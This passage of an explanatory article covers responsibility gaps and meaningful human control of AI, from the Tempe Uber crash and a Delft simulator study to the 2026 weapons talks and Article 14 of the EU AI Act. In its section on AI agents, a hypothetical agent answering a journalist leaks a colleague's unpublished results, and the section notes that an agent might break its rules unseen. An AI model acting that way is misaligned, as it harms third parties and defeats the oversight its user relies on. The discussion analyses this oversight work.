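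They conclude that the risk to enemy civilians must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. If a weapon meets both conditions, nobody is blameworthy for the civilians it still kills through malfunction. Governments have a duty to determine the required reliability and to license weapons only after thorough testing.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think Simpson and Müller assume, without showing, that someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as engineers can for a bridge. This is disputed because AI's behaviour is harder to predict and several parties influence it. They also worry that the standard "as low as technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, whereas courts have moved away from relying only on professional opinion in medical negligence cases.

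The worry about engineers is overstated, because Simpson and Müller describe the tolerance level as partly a moral standard and make public authorities responsible for it. The objection about reasonable care is stronger, at least for machines that keep learning after an authority has tested them.

### Why explanations and liability law are not enough

"Solutionism" is the belief that a new technical or legal tool can solve the problem by itself. One such tool is explainable AI, which lets people study how a system's inputs lead to its outputs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it is not sufficient, because an explanation may make sense only to a few experts and may arrive only after the accident, too late to help anyone prevent the harm. It is also not always necessary, since a trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it unlawfully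 kills, even if nobody can explain why it attacked them.

On the legal side, some scholars propose compensation without fault, and the European Parliament discussed "electronic personhood", a legal status for robots. Such rules can settle who pays, but they do not cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm, and they work poorly when many people each commit a small fault. A rich company may treat damages as a business expense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject neither tool, and they acknowledge that many supporters of each know it addresses only part of the problem.

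### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode, with a safety operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

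Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who wrote before the case ended, criticise the narrow idea of control behind the prosecution, which counted the operator as being in control because she could have intervened. Tracking also includes others whose plans shaped what happened. Uber wanted to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed the tests to attract technology companies.

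The four kinds of responsibility then fall on different people:

- **The operator** is culpable for her inattention, to the extent that she had a fair capacity to stay attentive. Tracing therefore raises the question of how well the company had studied and trained that capacity.
- **Uber** bears some culpability at first sight, and owes Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation of its decision to test there. Its active responsibility was to make the tests safe.
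- **The state authorities** also bear some culpability at first sight. They owe the public an account of why they allowed the tests, and had an active responsibility to protect road users.

This is a fairer description than one that mentions only the operator, but it assigns blame too readily on the basis of influence. Every agency that permits a technology has some reason for doing so, and whether Arizona's officials were culpable depends on what they knew about the danger. Tracing also has to end at a human being, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci name Uber without identifying anyone within it. The problem of many hands therefore arises again inside the company.

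### Doubts that the gaps exist or matter

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges believers in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, and makes no effort to identify the risks, is clearly to blame if it injures bystanders. She is more to blame if she knew the risk was high or wanted to cause harm. A gap can therefore arise only where people took due care and meant no harm.

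Königs uses the same point against Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry about incentives. Careless people remain open to blame, punishment and demands for compensation, so responsibility gaps do not excuse carelessness. This is a good answer if investigators can tell who was careless. With an opaque system they often cannot, and someone who expects to escape detection has little more incentive to be careful than someone with a valid excuse. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands and uses "responsible" to mean open to blame or praise, so his argument does not address either accountability gap.

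Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to Königs's claim that people can recognise such gaps without feeling any pressure to close them. Königs already answers this in a footnote, where he says that if a gap is problematic by definition, then his claim is that there are no gaps.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. According to Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard argues that either responsibility leads back to a human being, so there is no gap, or it leads to nobody, so the demand for a responsible person is illegitimate. The second half of this argument leaves out other demands that are legitimate. Even when nobody in the benefits office deserves blame and the family is wrong to demand a culprit, it can still rightly demand an explanation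 and a better procedure.

In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that the whole problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in the technology. For them, one of the key open questions is how much attitudes such as resentment matter. The answer affects Tigard's argument, since someone who thinks responsibility depends on these attitudes will not dismiss a victim's resentment so easily.

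Hindriks and Veluwenkamp prefer the term "control gap". A machine has a control gap if it is riskier than is morally acceptable, whether or not anybody is to blame for the harm it does. This directs attention to safety and, unlike "responsibility gap", the term applies to a dangerous car even if the manufacturer's chief executive is fully culpable. But an acceptably safe elevator has no control gap, and a passenger stranded in it may still have nobody to ask for an explanation. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp divides the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

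### Welcoming a gap, or volunteering to fill it

Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps rests on tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and any decision leaves justified regret. An example is deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. People can deny that the choice is tragic, accept responsibility for it, or delegate it. Delegating to other people moves the distress to them, as with the workers who review traumatic material for Facebook. Delegating to a machine avoids this because a machine feels no distress, but it brings relief only if nobody then traces the choice back to a human being.

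The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources remain as responsible as if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can itself be blameless, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He adds that people should not be blamed for tragic choices. This second point weakens his case for machines, because a doctor who made the choice herself would also be blameless, and the machine would spare her only distress.

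Danaher also accepts that companies might call a choice tragic to avoid responsibility, so he wants open deliberation before anyone delegates such a choice to a machine. Yet he sometimes favours opaque systems because they hide painful trade-offs. Welcoming a gap in culpability is easier to defend than welcoming one in moral accountability, because relatives of the patient who did not get the ventilator might accept that nobody was to blame and still want to know why the machine allocated it to someone else.

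Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, want people to fill the gaps voluntarily. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a program classifies it as benign. He defers to the program because it is more accurate than he is, and the patient dies of cancer. They think part of the responsibility for this error belongs to nobody, and they would share it out. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the program's recommendations and answer for past harm. Programmers and their companies would anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring.

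Lang and colleagues draw on Kiener's *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, which explores whether a person can take on responsibility through a speech act, such as saying "it was my fault". They consider it praiseworthy to take on this responsibility. In their view, refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, because everyone involved chose to use a program they knew would sometimes make errors nobody could explain.

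But if the hospital and the company understood and accepted the risk, tracing already leads to them, and they are acknowledging a responsibility they already have rather than volunteering for a new one. A declaration also doesn't give anyone the necessary capacities. Lang and colleagues themselves point out that nobody can determine why such a program misread a particular mammogram or explicitly instruct it not to misread similar ones. A company that accepts responsibility for preventing the next error may therefore be unable to prevent it.

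## Turning the conditions into designs, tests and rules

Accepting responsibility for a machine's next error means little unless the machine is designed so that someone can prevent it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave designers two abstract conditions and did not settle whose reasons the tracking condition requires a system to respond to. Later researchers have tried to make the conditions specific enough to design for and test.

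### Near and distant reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by their distance from the action. A driver's intention to steer left is a proximal reason because it comes just before the action and concerns little else. Distal reasons, such as plans, values and social norms, come earlier and cover many actions.

Suppose a driver comes up behind a tractor on a country road, just before a blind bend. Her nearest reason is her intention to steer left and pass it. Behind that is her plan to get home safely, and further back is society's aim of having roads on which few people die. If a partly automated car follows her steering exactly, it tracks her intention and will help her overtake despite the bend. If the car resists, it fails to track her intention but tracks her plan and society's aim. Conversely, as Baum and colleagues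 explain, a self-driving car can slow, merge and yield for the right immediate reasons and still fail to track its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

How much a person steers is therefore a poor measure of meaningful human control. A car with no steering wheel could be under more such control than an ordinary car with a reckless driver, provided it responded to what passengers and legislators want from traffic.

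An engineer can use the ordering to list what the driver, the manufacturer and the legislator each want, but not to decide who should prevail at the blind bend. The ordering also does not answer Veluwenkamp's objection, because both near and distant reasons can be motivating or normative.

### Four properties to design for

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a design team can aim for:

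1. People set an explicit moral boundary on the system's use, and the system stays within it.
2. The human and the machine have suitable and compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. The people who carry responsibility have the ability and authority to control the system accordingly.
4. The machine's actions link to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

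The first property extends the engineering idea of an "operational design domain", the set of conditions a driving system can handle, such as motorways in dry weather. The moral version also covers where the system *ought* to operate. A car might be able to pass a school at 50 km/h when the children are coming out, but its makers might still exclude that street at that hour. When the car reaches the boundary of this domain, it has to hand over control and responsibility in a way that a person can take up.

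The second property fails if a driver wrongly believes the car detects motorcyclists, or if the car's software treats a hand resting on the wheel as a wish to change lanes. The third fails if a driver is allowed to brake at any time but has stopped paying attention after an hour of watching, which was the issue with the safety operator in the Tempe crash. For the fourth, a company could record who approved each software update and what that person knew about its faults.

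The first two properties mostly serve tracking, and the last two mostly serve tracing. The third also corrects an omission in the 2018 tracing condition, because a person can meet both of its requirements without having any power to stop the machine.

### A test with 24 drivers

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues, including Cavalcante Siebert, tried to measure some of these properties in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology.

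Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h on a winding two-lane road, and participants had no pedals. The other vehicles drove at 40 km/h, so participants had to keep swerving into the oncoming lane to overtake. After one run of fully manual steering, each person drove eight automated runs of under two minutes, four in each of two modes:

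- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could both apply force to the wheel at the same time, and the driver corrected the car by steering against it.
- In traded control, the automation let go once the driver's force on the wheel passed a small threshold. It took over again gradually after the force had stayed below the threshold for more than a second.

The researchers programmed a failure into every automated run. The car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect him, and gave no warning. The researchers changed his position between runs so that participants could not learn where to expect him. They had told participants beforehand that the system might make such mistakes and that participants would need to intervene.

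After each run, participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether both were working towards the same goal, and whether they felt responsible. These ratings cover the second, third and fourth properties, but not the moral boundary, which a driver can't easily judge from one stretch of road.

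The main result is that the more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This fits participants' comments that they felt less in control when the car seemed to intend something different, felt unsafe or resisted their steering, and that gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go helped. George and colleagues recommend that designers make intervening effortless, have the car signal what it is about to do, and define clearly who has authority over the steering.

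The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. George and colleagues therefore treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general. Both steering modes were also simpler than state-of-the-art systems. The traded mode, for example, had no audible warnings or requests to take over.

Researchers had earlier used interviews with 103 Tesla users to assess partly automated cars on real roads. George and colleagues think one can infer from such interviews that these cars partly satisfy the conditions, but they note that the interviewers did not design their questions to measure meaningful human control.

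### Felt control and actual control

The ratings measure what drivers felt, but tracking depends on how the car would have behaved in other circumstances. Drivers can misjudge that, like the students who trusted the wolf-and-husky program.

Steering conflict is better evidence than questionnaire answers because it is measured at the wheel, but it shows only how well the car tracked one person's nearest reasons. A car that gave way whenever its driver touched the wheel would produce very little conflict, even if it could not detect motorcyclists. If a car resisted a drunk driver, there would be a great deal of conflict, and the driver would probably report that the car did not understand him, even though it was tracking reasons he accepts when sober.

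Feeling responsible does not establish tracing either, because whether drivers feel responsible does not show whether they knew, or had the opportunity to learn, what the car can do. Whatever they answered on the questionnaire, the participants in Delft met part of the tracing condition because the researchers had told them about the failures.

Low ratings are still a useful warning. If drivers in a simulator do not understand a car that was just explained to them, its manufacturer can hardly claim to have given ordinary buyers what they need to understand it. To test tracking itself, researchers would need to vary the reasons, for instance by asking the same driver to hurry on one run and to put safety first on the next, and see whether the car drove differently.

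### AI agents and the reasons behind an instruction

Near and distant reasons diverge more when a machine takes many steps on its own. Suppose the research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence asks it to answer a journalist quickly. The agent promptly sends an accurate reply that includes a colleague's unpublished results. It has followed her instruction but broken a commitment she never thought to mention.

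A human secretary would probably have known better. Baum and colleagues observe that employees absorb such commitments through training and conversation, and that a manager can ask an employee whether he understands why something matters. Nobody can rely on these methods with an AI agent. Monitoring the agent is not a good substitute, because it handles dozens of messages an hour. If its user had to approve each one, there would be little point in having an agent, and if she only looked at overall patterns, she would find the harm after it had happened.

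Baum and colleagues therefore want her to write the distant reasons down before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. It contains rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The agent acts within the agenda, and afterwards she inspects its logs and stated justifications and revises the agenda. Ordinary supervision consists largely of monitoring and intervening, whereas this proposal moves most of the work to before and after the agent acts.

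It can fail at four points, which Baum and colleagues call specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the journalist's case, the research leader might forget to include a rule on confidentiality. The software might turn her rule into a narrower one that blocks attachments but not summaries. The agent might break a correctly translated rule, or the leader might miss the breach in the logs. Separating these failures helps with tracing, since a forgotten rule leads back to the leader and a badly translated one leads to whoever built the software.

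The agenda contributes less to tracking than it appears to, because a written rule shows that somebody considered confidentiality, not that the agent responds to it. The research leader could check whether it does by giving the agent the same message twice, once with the results marked confidential and once with permission to share them. She could run such a check only for reasons she had thought of.

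### The weapons talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that regulates types of weapon through separate protocols. At its review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, the parties did not agree to negotiate a new protocol (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

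The conference's final document gives the convention's expert group two more years to draft a document on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, "without prejudging its nature", according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group will report in 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol. The United States had argued for a non-binding text, while Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states had wanted negotiations on a protocol. Because the group works by consensus, a single state can block either result.

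The conference also endorsed the "elements" that the experts had adopted on 4 September. They are the closest thing to an international text on human control of weapons, and they can be compared with the two conditions.

On tracking, the elements require "control and human judgment" so that the use of a weapon complies with the law. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, states should suitably limit an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and should be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. These limits resemble Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' moral boundary. They reduce the number of situations in which a weapon can go wrong, but they do not make it respond correctly in those that remain. For example, a weapon confined to one valley for one hour may still be unable to recognise a surrendering soldier.

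The elements also cover fewer reasons than earlier drafts did. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. A draft had covered all international law, but the final version refers only to the law of armed conflict. It also drops ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had required that people be able to demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a weapon that is neither predictable nor explainable.

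In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the draft elements as reflecting areas of convergence among states. By November, however, it was pointing out that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but had still not reached the final text.

The elements do more for tracing. They call for a responsible human chain of command and measures against people's tendency to over-rely on machines, and they state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the expert group's chair explained on 3 September that understanding itself is difficult to ensure, so the text requires only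 that people *can* understand. This wording is close to the philosophers' phrase "in a position to understand".

The statement that responsibility cannot pass to a machine rules out the machine but doesn't identify who is responsible. It would still be true if programmers understood the weapon and commanders accepted responsibility, but nobody did both. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also no longer refers to design and development. That makes it harder to hold the programmers responsible at all.

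The definition of the weapons adds to the difficulty because it covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the component that finds the target and the one that confirms it may change with the circumstances. Sometimes nobody can say in advance which combination makes up the weapon, which makes training a commander to understand "the system" a much vaguer task than training her to understand a particular missile.

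Several governments also made clear that they thought they were accepting very little. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept the second point, since they allow control at a distance. Russia said, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control is important and that each state should decide on its forms and methods. With that much freedom, states could use "human control" to describe either decisions by a carefully trained commander or somebody pressing a button when a light goes on.

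The word "meaningful" has fallen out of favour. The experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, one side event at the experts' last session was on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The overlap between the elements and the philosophers' conditions is not evidence that diplomats drew on the theory, since Article 36 had made similar demands years earlier.

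### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a binding rule on a related idea, human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The provider must enable the people who oversee a system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

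- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

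The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as software that assesses whether people qualify for welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already subject to EU safety law. The Act largely leaves out two of the standard examples of the responsibility gap, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation.

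Article 14 mainly supports the tracing condition. A caseworker in the benefits office would have to be able to understand the software's limits and overrule it, which covers the first half of that condition and most of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' second and third properties. The article does not require her to understand her own part in the decision, or that others may legitimately hold her to account. An office could give her the training and the stop button, set her a target of 200 files a day, and blame her for the mistakes she missed. The duty to give her real authority helps prevent this only if a regulator looks at her workload as well as her job description.

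The article does little for tracking. The risks it wants oversight to reduce reflect society's distant reasons, but it relies on a person to notice when the software departs from those reasons. Other parts of the Act deal with accuracy and risk management, but none requires a system's behaviour to change with the reasons of the people it serves. Software that penalised benefit applicants for a gap in their paperwork could be accurate on average and easy to override, and still fail to respond to the reason benefits exist.

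Baum and colleagues think their anticipatory oversight is arguably in line with Article 14, even though the article concerns the period when a system is in use. They argue that setting an agent's agenda and inspecting its logs are part of operating it, because they recur with every task. This reading is plausible as long as the overseer can also interrupt the agent while it works, which their escalation conditions are meant to allow. Here, philosophers are interpreting a rule that already exists, and the Act does not use the term "meaningful human control". Its resemblance to the theory is no better evidence that the theory influenced it than the weapons text's resemblance is.
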